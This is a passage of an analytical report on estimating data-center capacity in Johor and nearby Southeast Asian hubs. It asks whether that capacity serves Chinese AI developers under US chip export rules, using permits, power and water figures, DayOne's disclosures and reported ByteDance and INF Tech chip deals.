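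Johor rejected four of 14 data-center applications from foreign operators between June and November 2024, mainly because the applicants had not shown how they would save water and energy, according to New Straits Times' *Johor rejects 30 per cent of data centre bids* (2024). Malay Mail (2024) reported that some had chosen places without adequate utilities. None of the published reasons concerned the applicants' customers or chips. An approval is therefore evidence that officials accepted a project's resource plans, but little evidence of whether anyone examined its end users.

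The state tightened its water rules in late 2025 by banning two categories of data center that could each need up to 50 million liters a day per site, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). That is more than twice the 21.3 million liters a day that the state had approved for all 19 of its operating data centers by November 2026. Those 19 had asked for 73.1 million.

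EconoTimes describes the 21.3 million liters as water the data centers "use", but Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) calls it approved supply. Like contracted demand for electricity, approved supply is a limit, and actual use could be much lower.

A water limit can in principle be converted into megawatts. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters a site uses for each kilowatt-hour of electricity that its computing equipment consumes:

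IT energy per day = water per day ÷ WUE

An analyst can't estimate a site's computing capacity from its water allocation without knowing how the site is cooled. Johor allows a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of up to 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computing equipment. At that rate, 21.3 million liters a day would cool machines using 11.8 million kilowatt-hours a day, a continuous load of about 490 megawatts. But Bernama's *Johor Data Centre Projects To Undergo Rigorous Assessment Before Approval* (2026) gives a WUE of 0.05 to 0.2 for systems that bring liquid directly to the chips or submerge them in it. Even at 0.2, the same water would be enough for about 4,400 megawatts. Some sites also cool with recycled sewage water, which the state's total for treated drinking water leaves out.

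Approvals also don't guarantee that a site will open. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Johor had approved 42 data-center projects in the second quarter of 2025. That was probably a running total, since AMRO's list for 2024 had only 40 existing and future sites in the state. Either way, only 19 were operating in November 2026. A month earlier, the federal investment minister had warned that states sometimes approve projects without considering whether they have enough water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

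Malaysian policy now favors AI. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament on 24 February 2026 that the government had stopped new applications for data centers unrelated to AI. Bernama's *Non-AI Data Centres Restricted, Power and Water Supply Sufficient* (2026) quotes him as saying the restriction had already been in place for nearly two years.

The restriction makes it more likely that a recently approved hall was planned for AI. It also gives every developer a reason to call its project an AI data center, so the label is less informative. YTL converted most of its planned AI capacity at Kulai to colocation while the restriction was apparently in force. A project also counts as AI-related whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

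### Public access in the United States, Indonesia and Thailand

Outsiders can learn more from permits in the United States, where a large group of diesel backup generators usually needs an air-quality permit. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, posts these permits online. A typical one lists each generator and its rated power. If a site had 44 generators of 2.5 megawatts each and four were spares, the other 40 could supply 100 megawatts, so the operator presumably designed the whole facility for about that much. An analyst who counted the spares as well would overestimate the facility's power demand by 10%.

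Other US records, including the permit for Google's cooling towers in Omaha and xAI's permission for 15 gas turbines in Memphis, have helped check estimates from images. Malaysia also regulates diesel generators, and its national planning guideline lists them among the parts of a data center. But Johor doesn't appear to publish anything as detailed as Virginia's permits.

US permits, much like Malaysian ones, are limited evidence of who uses a site. The permit holder is normally the company that owns or runs the equipment, which may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. A cloud provider does not need a new air permit when it takes on another customer.

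Indonesia and Thailand are harder to compare because less is known about their files. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) describes the rules in both countries as more fragmented than Malaysia's, and notes that Indonesia has no single office where an investor can get approval. An Indonesian official may have to collect from several agencies the information that Johor's committee gets in one application. This may be easier in Batam, where one agency, BP Batam, manages the island's land and handles many business permits.

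Malaysia's more orderly system mainly helps its own officials. Foreign researchers can see little of a Johor application outside the 21 days the law gives neighbors to object. At Kota Damansara, outside Kuala Lumpur, a developer's notice gave residents only seven days, and the city council made the developer extend the period. The developer's consultant withdrew the application after residents and their member of Parliament objected. The public learned about the project because people lived next door, and an industrial park on a former plantation is less likely to have neighbors.

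### From landowner to final user

PLANMalaysia's guideline distinguishes the property company that constructs a building from the operating company that runs it and finds tenants. It also distinguishes both from cloud providers and from the digital services, such as Facebook, that run on the cloud providers' machines. For export controls, the owner of the chips matters as well.

| Role | What the company does | Records that may name it |
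|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Holds the land title | Land registry, planning application |
| Developer | Pays for the building | Planning application, construction contracts |
| Operator | Runs the power and cooling | State application, electricity contract, business license |
| Tenant | Leases space and power | Lease, client list, lender documents, prospectus |
| Chip owner | Buys the servers | Sales and customs records, equipment loans |
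| Final user | Runs its software on the chips | Cloud contract, access logs |

Permits normally identify a site's operator but not its tenants. Johor's client list names the tenants, though even a truthful list could omit the chip owner and the final user.

Stock-exchange filings sometimes identify a data center's tenant. In 2024 the listed developer Sime Darby Property announced that it would build a data center at Elmina Business Park, in Selangor, and lease it to Pearl Computing Malaysia, a Google subsidiary. RHB put the first phase at about 100 megawatts, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. A researcher who found only the name Pearl Computing in a planning file might not have connected it with Google. Malaysia's companies registry sells records of directors and shareholders, which researchers can often use to trace a company to its parent.

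Listed construction firms also announce large contracts, usually with the value and a completion date, which help to date a building and estimate its size. But the named client is generally the developer, because the builder has no contract with whoever later rents the machines.

Conventus Law explains that lenders to Malaysian data centers examine the land, approvals, power agreements and tenants, including the terms of important leases. They have good reason to be thorough because rent will repay the loan. A loan file should therefore be better evidence of who the tenant is than an operator's press release, but it is confidential, and outsiders may learn only the size of the loan.

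An operator that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose some information about its customers. Accounting rules generally require it to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. DayOne's disclosures under these rules are the clearest public evidence of a large Chinese tenant in the region.

### ByteDance's plan in Malaysia

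The largest reported rental of advanced chips to a Chinese company in Malaysia involves ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips there, in 500 racks worth more than $2.5 billion.

w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) traces the story to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Aolani was to buy the racks from Aivres, a company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. The two accounts appear to rest on the same original report, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Nvidia did confirm that it had no objection, and considered the deal consistent with the export rules of the time.

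The figures are consistent, since 500 racks of 72 chips each hold 36,000 chips. But w.media at one point calls the 500 racks "GPUs", an error that would reduce an estimate of the computing load from about 70 megawatts to about one. The headline also goes beyond the evidence. In March 2026 Aolani was operating hardware worth about $100 million, and the plan was for roughly 25 times that much. The number of racks that have since arrived is not public.

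A rack of this type draws about 120 to 132 kilowatts. Five hundred of them need 68 to 75 megawatts of IT power, including Epoch AI's allowance for other computing equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need around 100 megawatts, or about 7% of the load that TNB metered at all of Malaysia's data centers in August 2026.

A cluster this large should show up in satellite images of the cooling plant and in the site's electricity use, but neither would have linked it to ByteDance. An analyst would have seen a 100-megawatt data center, or several smaller ones, in a country where Microsoft and Oracle were also building. The people who knew who was using it worked at ByteDance, Aolani and their suppliers.

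The deal was reported before the November 2026 rule. The 36,000 chips have more than 100 times the computing power that triggers the rule's license requirement, so Aolani would now need a license to provide them. If it was already serving ByteDance above that threshold when the rule took effect, it has until 17 February 2027 to get one. A new shipment would also need a license because Aolani has no US parent.

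### INF Tech's racks in Jakarta

A smaller deal in Indonesia is documented in more detail, and it is unusually clear who owned the chips and who the final user was. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was getting access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data center. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison had bought the 32 racks, also from Aivres, and the hardware stayed in Indonesia.

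The reported details are enough to estimate the cluster's power:

Chips = 32 racks × 72 = 2,304

Rack power = 32 × 120 to 132 kilowatts = 3.8 to 4.2 megawatts

IT power = rack power × 1.14 = 4.4 to 4.8 megawatts

Facility power = IT power × 1.4 = 6.1 to 6.7 megawatts

The cluster therefore needs a little under 5 megawatts of IT power. These are maximum figures, and the average load would be lower if the chips were sometimes idle.

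Satellite images very likely could not have revealed this cluster. It is smaller than any site that Clymer's image classifier detected, and its 32 racks can fit in one room of an existing building. The extra cooling might be a few more chillers on a roof that already had some. Indosat's electricity meter could have shown a lasting increase of several megawatts, which would have helped date the installation, but any other large customer could have caused the same increase.

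Yet the cluster is well above the level that concerns US officials. At the B200's TPP of about 36,000 per chip, the total is about 83 million, seven times the license threshold. Purchase records would have been the best place to look for the cluster. Both this deal and Aolani's were orders for complete racks from the same server maker, and a seller that asks who will use its machines can find out before they are switched on.

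### Reports of training offshore

Two weeks after the INF Tech story, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. Its sources said offshore training had increased since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. The companies typically leased capacity in data centers owned and run by foreign firms.

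This is good evidence that the practice existed, since people with direct knowledge described it and the two other deals fit the pattern, but it gives little idea of the scale. Without chip counts or addresses, nobody can match the report to a particular hall or subtract the capacity from Johor's total.

Power data could have supported the claim only weakly, since Alibaba's training would look the same in it as Microsoft's. The finished model is also a file that its owner can copy to China and run on Chinese-made chips, as w.media notes. This would cause no visible change in Johor, except perhaps a drop in load when the training run ended.

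### DayOne's owners and customers

DayOne, which runs the large Nusajaya campus, has Chinese origins, some Chinese ownership and a very large Chinese customer. Each of these facts has a different bearing on export controls, though they are easy to confuse.

Shanghai-based GDS Holdings set up DayOne in 2022 as GDS International (Cole, 2026, *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS' Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO*). The company took its current name in early 2025, and analysts saw the change partly as a way to distance it from its Chinese parent. DayOne (2026) now describes itself as independent and headquartered in Singapore.

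The ownership figures support much of that description. GDS held an estimated 24% before January 2026 and about 19.9% in late April. DoNews, a Chinese technology site that summarized the prospectus, puts GDS's latest stake at 19.4%. The American investment firm Coatue and the Asian firm Hillhouse each hold slightly more, at about 19.5%. But William Huang, who runs GDS, chaired both companies as of June 2026, so GDS may have more influence than its shares alone would give it.

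A 19.4% shareholder is not ordinarily an ultimate parent, so DayOne probably does not count as a Chinese company under the US rules. The shared chairman still gives officials a reason to look closely. DayOne's status may matter less than it seems, because its customers install their own servers.

DayOne filed publicly for a US share listing on 5 October 2026, according to The Star's *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, DayOne disclosed that one unnamed customer, a technology company with a leading short-video platform, provided 69.4% of revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026. The Information identified the customer as ByteDance, according to 郑, which is probably right because the description fits few other companies.

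Oracle is the second-largest customer, with about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026. It is an American company, but it also rents computing to others, so its lease doesn't identify the final user either.

If all of DayOne's customers paid similar prices, ByteDance's 69% share of revenue would mean it was paying for about 460 of the 666 megawatts that DayOne was billing in June 2026. That capacity was spread over several countries, and the prospectus figures reported in the press don't show how much of it was in Johor. ByteDance's share should fall as new customers arrive, because its 838 megawatts of bookings are about 36% of the 2,300 megawatts that DayOne had sold by September.

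DayOne also claims about 33% of the data-center market in Singapore, Johor and Batam, 智东西 reported. Although that share is based on bookings, which include halls that haven't been built yet, it makes DayOne's customer list one of the most important records in the region. The list may become outdated, because the company will have less reason to publish new figures if it never goes public. In October it was considering a smaller share sale or a delay.

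The prospectus does not identify who owns any advanced chips in ByteDance's halls. ByteDance would have needed a US license to buy them itself, so if it supplied its own servers at Nusajaya, they might contain older or less advanced chips, or no AI chips at all. A company without a Chinese parent might instead own the chips and rent them to ByteDance, as Aolani planned to do elsewhere in Malaysia. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that the campus holds H100s and B300s, so it is most likely to be right if the chips belong to an owner not named in the permits or the prospectus.

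The November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems may cover some of the chips, since ByteDance reportedly booked the capacity for video and online shopping. A lease can show that ByteDance is the tenant, but officials would need technical records from ByteDance or the chips' owner to determine how the chips are used.

Chinese ownership of a data center is also a poor guide to its users. ZDATA, a Chinese company, operates one in Johor, and Chinese cloud companies and data-center operators are expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). Any of them could rent space to a Malaysian bank or an American software company. INF Tech got its chips through an Indonesian telecommunications company, so a search limited to Chinese-owned buildings would have missed it.

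## Whether capacity beyond local demand points to Chinese users

Leases and client lists are mostly confidential, so some observers infer who the customers are from the size of the industry. In The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions*, Joe Gao, a board member of an investment firm that specializes in Chinese AI businesses, argued that Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand had limited demand of their own for so much high-end computing, which made Chinese companies crucial customers. Extended to export controls, the argument has four steps:

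1. Johor has more computing capacity than local users need.
2. The surplus must serve customers somewhere else.
3. Chinese companies are the likeliest customers, because they can't freely buy the best chips at home.
4. The surplus is therefore a sign of use that US rules restrict.

Gao did not take the last step, and described Malaysia as a legal place to obtain advanced chips.

### Estimating local demand

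Nobody publishes how much computing Malaysians use, so analysts borrow a ratio from another country:

Local demand = population ÷ people per megawatt in the comparison country

Cushman & Wakefield's *Malaysia, Thailand, Japan set pace on Asia Pacific data centre construction* (2025) gives about 30,000 people per megawatt of data-center capacity for the United States, 94,000 for Japan and almost 800,000 for Thailand. The average for Asia-Pacific markets is over 350,000. Malaysia has about 35 million people, and its GDP was about $420 billion in 2024. The table applies each ratio to Malaysia's population, then applies the corresponding megawatts per dollar of GDP to Malaysia's GDP.

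| Comparison | Malaysian demand by population | Malaysian demand by GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 44 megawatts | 70 megawatts |
| Asia-Pacific average | 100 megawatts | Not calculated |
| Japan | 370 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| United States | 1,170 megawatts | 160 megawatts |

Estimates of Malaysian demand based on population differ by a factor of 27, depending on which country's ratio of data-center capacity to people is used. At the US ratio, Malaysians alone could use all the capacity now running in Johor, which *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) puts at 1,110 megawatts of IT power. That ratio greatly overstates Malaysian demand, because Americans are far richer and US data centers also serve foreigners. Scaling by GDP instead of population corrects for income and reduces the difference between estimates to a factor of 2.3.

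The GDP figures may still be too low. Cushman & Wakefield's ratio for Malaysia counts only colocation, and its US ratio may do the same. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates that 48% of US capacity is in data centers that companies built for themselves. Adding those would raise the estimate based on US GDP to about 310 megawatts. Demand has also grown since 2024. Malaysia's own ratio, about 60,000 people per megawatt, can't be used here because it already includes the Johor capacity that the estimate is meant to explain.

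Local demand can also be estimated from cloud spending. If Malaysian customers spent $2 billion a year on cloud services, and providers earned $10 million a year per megawatt, those customers would need 200 megawatts. Both numbers are hypothetical, and the second is hard to estimate because a megawatt of AI chips earns much more than a megawatt of storage. Some of the spending also pays for servers in Singapore.

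Malaysia probably needs between 70 and 310 megawatts, and Johor alone has more capacity than that. But "local" could reasonably mean all of Southeast Asia. According to Cushman & Wakefield, Kuala Lumpur mainly serves Malaysian customers and Johor mainly serves the region. CAICT's *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), from a Chinese state research institute, puts the capacity of the region's six main markets at just over 4.4 gigawatts in 2025. Those markets have about 600 million people and would need 6.4 gigawatts to match Japan's capacity per person, so the region as a whole would have a shortage.

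The GDP ratio gives the opposite answer. Southeast Asia's combined GDP is about the same as Japan's, so the region would need only about 1.3 gigawatts. Population is probably the better guide to demand for social media and video, because a student in Jakarta may watch as many clips as one in Osaka. GDP is a better guide to demand for the computing that banks and manufacturers buy. Johor serves both kinds of customer, so the size of any regional surplus is very uncertain.

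### Whether the surplus serves anyone

Subtracting local demand from an announced total would leave a surplus made up mostly of data halls that haven't been built. Yaacob reports 4,198 megawatts of total stock in Johor, but that includes 602 under construction and 2,486 in planning. DC Byte's *Johor* lists a supply of 6,521 megawatts, which also includes early-stage projects. TechRepublic cites a pipeline figure of 8,542 megawatts from the property consultancy Knight Frank, nearly eight times what is running. Many of these projects are campuses of 200 to 300 megawatts that developers will extend as demand appears, according to w.media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* (2025).

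Johor's existing colocation halls are almost fully leased, with a vacancy rate of 0.7%, compared with 4.9% in Singapore and 20.5% in Jakarta. Knight Frank and Cushman & Wakefield both report the Johor rate, and both put running capacity at exactly 1,110 megawatts. They may share data, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

A leased hall can still be partly idle. Malaysian data centers drew 1,374 megawatts in August 2026. If 80% of that was in Johor, and cooling and other overhead added a third to the computers' own use, the computers in Johor were drawing about 830 megawatts, 280 less than their capacity. Part of the gap is normal, since servers rarely all run at full power, but some tenants have probably leased space they haven't filled.

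Ghosal and Thian (2025), in *Malaysia is betting on data centers to boost its economy*, reported for the Associated Press that only a small portion of Malaysia's data-center capacity is for Malaysian users, while the rest serves East Asia, China and Europe through undersea cables. The first two steps of the argument therefore hold up fairly well for Johor's operating capacity.

### Residual capacity in Johor

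The table subtracts each identified use from Johor's running capacity to find how much is left. The deductions, in megawatts of IT power, are rough judgments based on published figures.

| Item | Smallest deductions | Middle | Largest deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running capacity | 1,110 | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| Malaysian customers | 20 | 110 | 200 |
| Singapore's overflow | 50 | 190 | 330 |
| US cloud companies | 60 | 185 | 310 |
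| Regional video, social media and shopping | 50 | 200 | 350 |
| Empty or idle capacity | 10 | 145 | 280 |
| Residual capacity | 920 | 280 | 0 |

The range for Malaysian customers is lower than the national estimate because data centers in Kuala Lumpur serve many of those customers. The upper figure for Singapore's overflow is based on three assumptions: Singapore had 1,000 megawatts of data-center capacity when it stopped approving data centers in 2019, that capacity would have grown by 10% a year for three years without the halt, and all of that growth went to Johor. The lower figure is based on the assumption that most of the growth went elsewhere or returned to Singapore after the halt.

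The lower figure for US companies counts only Oracle, which provided about 15% of DayOne's revenue in early 2026. The same share of the 390 megawatts that DayOne had in Johor that January is about 60 megawatts. The upper figure is based on a forecast by Kenanga, a Malaysian research house, reported in Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Kenanga estimated that the largest US cloud companies could move 36% of their overseas capacity home, which would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline. This implies that these companies account for about 28% of the pipeline. The same share of Johor's running capacity would be about 310 megawatts. Their share of running capacity may be smaller today, because Microsoft has not given an opening date for its planned Johor cloud region.

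The row for regional services depends mainly on ByteDance, which provides 69% of DayOne's revenue. If it provided the same share in Johor, it would be paying for about 270 megawatts there. The upper figure assumes that ByteDance uses all of this for video and shopping, and adds 80 megawatts for other companies such as Sea Group, the Singaporean owner of the shopping platform Shopee. The lower figure allows for ByteDance using most of its space to develop AI. DC Byte says operators in Johor build to order for regional technology companies, and names ByteDance and Sea as examples.

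The largest deductions add up to 1,470 megawatts, more capacity than Johor has, so they can't all be right. If each deduction were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the residual would have an 80% chance of being between about 65 and 495 megawatts. Even that range is narrower than current knowledge justifies. Some categories also overlap. For example, a video company that couldn't expand in Singapore counts as both overflow and a regional service, and deducting it twice makes the residual too small.

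A residual of 280 megawatts would power about 190,000 H100s, or 250 times the license threshold in the November 2026 rule. But the 80% range is 430 megawatts wide, enough for nearly 400 customers at the threshold, so the calculation can't show whether there are many such customers or few. The residual also includes Japanese, Korean and European customers and any errors in the other rows, so it doesn't measure Chinese demand alone.

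Oracle reportedly rents chips to ByteDance in Southeast Asia, so subtracting Oracle's data halls as "American" could also remove the Chinese use an investigator is looking for.

### A shorter calculation for Batam

No public figure separates Batam's running capacity from the rest of Indonesia's, but CAICT's numbers put an upper limit on it. Indonesia had about 900 megawatts in 2025, more than 80% of it in Jakarta, so the rest of the country, including Batam, had less than 180 megawatts.

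Batam has about 1.3 million people, who would need about 4 megawatts at Indonesia's national average of one megawatt per 310,000 people, or about 43 at the US ratio. If Batam had all 180 megawatts and the same 20.5% vacancy as Jakarta, its occupied capacity would exceed local demand by 100 to 140 megawatts. That surplus would still include Singapore's overflow, the main reason to build in Batam. The true surplus is probably much smaller, since West Java and other places share the 180 megawatts.

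Counting planned capacity would make the surplus much larger. Firmus Technologies plans a 360-megawatt AI data center on Batam, according to TechRepublic, and DayOne's contract at Kabil could support about 320 megawatts of computing. Together, they come to nearly four times the upper limit on Batam's operating capacity in 2025. If both open, Batam will have far more capacity than local demand requires, whoever the customers are.

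### Other places with a surplus

Several of the world's best-known data-center markets are lawful hubs with far more capacity than their residents could use, which makes Johor's surplus less suspicious. The figures for Northern Virginia and Ireland are approximate, and Ireland's is an average load, so its capacity is higher.

| Place | Data centers | Population | People per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
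| Northern Virginia | About 4,000 megawatts | 3.2 million | 800 |
| Johor | 1,110 megawatts | 4.2 million | 3,800 |
| Singapore | 1,118 megawatts | 6.1 million | 5,500 |
| Ireland | About 800 megawatts | 5.4 million | 6,800 |

Northern Virginia has nearly five times as much capacity per person as Johor. It was an early connection point for internet networks, and cheap power and tax breaks kept companies building there. Ireland attracted the European headquarters of US technology companies, and data centers now use more than a fifth of its electricity. Ghosal and Thian reported that Dublin had more capacity than all of Malaysia in early 2025.

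AMRO describes cloud computing, data hosting and processing for foreign customers as service exports, and cites Ireland and Singapore as countries that have built on them. Malaysia offers the same kind of service, and its average electricity price is the lowest in the ASEAN-5 (usually Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand). AMRO also says that Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China attracts investment from both.

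Singapore and Ireland are imperfect comparisons because both have Chinese customers. Chinese companies have always been able to buy computing in Singapore, and TikTok keeps European users' data in Dublin. But Ireland's capacity exceeds local demand just as Johor's does, and few people would infer from that surplus that Ireland was training Chinese AI models.

### How little a surplus changes the odds

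An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh this. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a hub hosts a large amount of restricted Chinese computing. If it does, there is a 95% chance that its capacity exceeds local demand. Because lawful hubs export computing too, suppose that 80% of the hubs without restricted use also have a surplus. Bayes' rule gives the probability of restricted use once the investigator has seen the surplus:

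(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.34

The surplus raises the probability from 30% to 34%. If only 10% of lawful hubs had a surplus, it would have raised the probability to 80%. So the result depends almost entirely on how common surpluses are among lawful hubs, and the examples of Ireland and Northern Virginia suggest they are very common.

Better evidence would change the probability much more than the megawatt calculation did. Suppose the investigator then finds an order for AI servers that names a Chinese developer as the user. If such an order is ten times as likely to turn up at a hub with restricted use as at one without, the probability would rise from 34% to 84%.

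### What people in the industry say about the customers

The case that the customers are Chinese is much stronger when it rests on people who know the tenants. Industry stakeholders cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) estimated that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. Gao called Chinese companies the "primary clients" of data centers in Malaysia and nearby countries. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

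Garcia Herrero's estimate is the most careful because it starts from known owners and tenants and gives a range. Garcia Herrero links 32% of running capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The share is above 45% for Malaysia and Thailand. Garcia Herrero warns that there are no public data on how much capacity serves Chinese firms.

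The two ends of the range imply that about 31% of capacity has unknown tenants and 37% has known tenants with no link to China. If the unknown tenants divide in the same proportions as the known ones, the Chinese share is about 46%. It could be higher, because a company has more reason to conceal a Chinese customer than to conceal Microsoft.

The Johor calculation gives a similar answer. If Chinese users accounted for all of the middle residual of 280 megawatts and the 200 megawatts of regional services, they would be using 43% of running capacity. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, since DayOne's revenue from ByteDance probably influences both.

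The former project manager told Mustaffa that operators "may have" signed for large amounts of power, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. If that applied to all of TNB's supply agreements, the Chinese share would be more than 4 gigawatts. The largest Chinese booking on record, ByteDance's with DayOne, is 838 megawatts across three countries. The reservations were probably closer to sales forecasts than to a list of tenants, so they are good evidence that developers expected Chinese demand but not of how much has arrived.

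American demand is substantial too. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor across all industries in the first nine months of 2026, investing about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore invested around RM38 billion each. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* found ByteDance, Tencent, Microsoft and Oracle in Johor's technology parks. Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, reported that Microsoft and Google were driving the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia. American companies may therefore account for a larger share of a surplus that opens in 2027 than they did of the one that opened in 2024.

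### From Chinese customers to restricted use

Even a confirmed Chinese tenant may be serving people nearby. Cory (2026), in *Nigel Cory Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that Chinese platforms handle about half the value of online shopping in Southeast Asia's key economies. These platforms need servers in the region. An order placed in Jakarta on TikTok Shop and processed in Johor is both regional demand and Chinese use, so the two categories are not mutually exclusive.

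The Star reported that many Chinese companies were using Malaysian data centers to store data from their overseas shopping, video and social media businesses. But Alex Liew, chairman of the Malaysian technology trade association PIKOM, said in the same article that Chinese companies were by then mainly looking to train AI models and store the data their AI systems produce. Both can be true, since older halls may hold data from the overseas businesses and newer ones the AI chips, but nobody has published the proportions.

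Evidence of Chinese users would also not show that a rule was broken, because renting chips to a Chinese developer was generally lawful when most of these halls opened, and the new rule exempts recommender systems. Teoh reports that Nvidia required its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offered. A partner with 45% Chinese customers was within those terms, so the industry's estimate of "about half" could describe a market that was mostly following the rules of the time.

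Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and says that Southeast Asia supplies two thirds of overseas rentals. Southeast Asia would then provide about 15% of all the computing China uses. These figures are a better reason to think that restricted use is large than any comparison of Johor's megawatts with its population, because they are estimates of the rentals themselves rather than inferences from a surplus.

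### The November 2026 rule as a test

Surplus capacity alone can't show how much of Johor's data-center space Chinese AI developers use, but a law requiring a license to serve them can test this. If they use much of it, the law should leave halls empty and new projects without customers, whereas most operators should carry on if these developers are a small part of the market.

The early reaction from lenders and investors was severe. On 13 November, before the government had issued the controls the industry expected, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers were on hold and could stay that way for up to six months. YTL Power had lost an eighth of its market value that week. On 17 November, as details of the rule spread, shares in MN Holdings, which builds substations and lays power cables, fell by as much as 19% during the day, according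 to EconoTimes. The former project manager expected that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

These reports fit the theory that Chinese demand was supporting the market, but they fit several other theories too. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia if the buyer has no US parent company. A Malaysian operator with only Japanese customers could lose its financing for that reason alone. One of Teoh's bankers said that an operator that can't import chips has no computing to sell.

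YTL's fall may reflect investors' worry about Megaspeed, a tenant under investigation, more than about Chinese demand in general. The fall followed revelations about Megaspeed that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign, and investors were trying to work out how much of YTL's capacity Megaspeed rented.

A third cause is President Trump's plan to keep US companies from building data centers abroad, which would reduce capacity rather than add to a surplus. Kenanga estimates that the plan could affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline, a figure that concerns American customers. If Microsoft canceled a campus in Johor in 2027, an analyst who attributed every cancellation to lost Chinese demand would mistake it for evidence of Chinese use.

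The industry also had problems before November. In July, S&P Global Ratings said it was in "reset mode" and estimated that developers would need around $20 billion over three years for buildings and equipment, according to Xinhua's *S&P expects Malaysia to triple data center capacity by 2030* (2026). *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026) reported protests that month over a complex at Johor's southern tip, the first of their kind in the country. Yaacob listed higher utility costs, minimum power use and stricter approval standards among the pressures on operators. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reported existing questions about the industry's financing and returns.

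Paused loans are better evidence of lenders' uncertainty than of who uses the existing halls. Differences between projects would be more informative. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. If those projects fail while similar ones with Japanese or Malaysian tenants go ahead, the license requirement for chip shipments can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to both.

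Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, canceled leases, license approvals for Chinese tenants, and whether US companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. Johor's vacancy rate is also worth watching because it is only 0.7%, so any large change would be an increase. None of these indicators was conclusive by early December 2026, more than two months before the licensing deadline for existing data centers.

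Electricity use could eventually provide the most direct evidence. If the middle residual of 280 megawatts belonged to Chinese developers who then left, Malaysia's metered data-center load would fall by about 370 megawatts, or 27% of the August figure. A drop that size would be obvious if it happened at once. But the load was growing by more than 50 megawatts a month in 2026, so new halls could offset the drop if the developers left over seven months. The load might not fall at all if the developers obtained licenses or other customers took over their chips.

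## Comparing imported chips with the power available to run them

A shortage of power for the chips a company has imported is more useful for investigating diversion than a surplus of data halls, which can at most suggest that someone is renting computing to customers abroad.

### How the test works

The test needs the number of chips, the power each one requires and the capacity of the buyer's sites:

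Power needed = imported chips × IT power per chip

Shortage = power needed − IT power at the buyer's sites

Including Epoch AI's allowances for servers and networks, an H100 or H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power and a Blackwell chip about 2. Suppose a company has imported 10,000 H100s and leases 9 megawatts in Johor. The chips need 15 megawatts, 6 more than the company leases, so about 4,000 of them can't be running there at full power.

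Those 4,000 chips could be in a warehouse because their building is late, or running in a hall that the investigator hasn't found. The company could also have shipped them onward, which might be lawful if, for example, it had resold them to a bank in Singapore. The investigator can use the shortage to work out how many chips to ask about, but not where they are.

If the company leased 20 megawatts instead of 9, there would be no shortage. The calculation would be the same whether it served local customers or rented every chip to a developer in Beijing. The chips could also still have been diverted, because a lease shows only that there is room for them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes cases in which smugglers removed chips from servers after an inspection, and an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost"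 data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits. Meter readings are harder to fake, because a hall with 10,000 busy H100s draws about 15 megawatts for its computers, while a hall of empty server cases draws almost nothing.

### Megaspeed's imports

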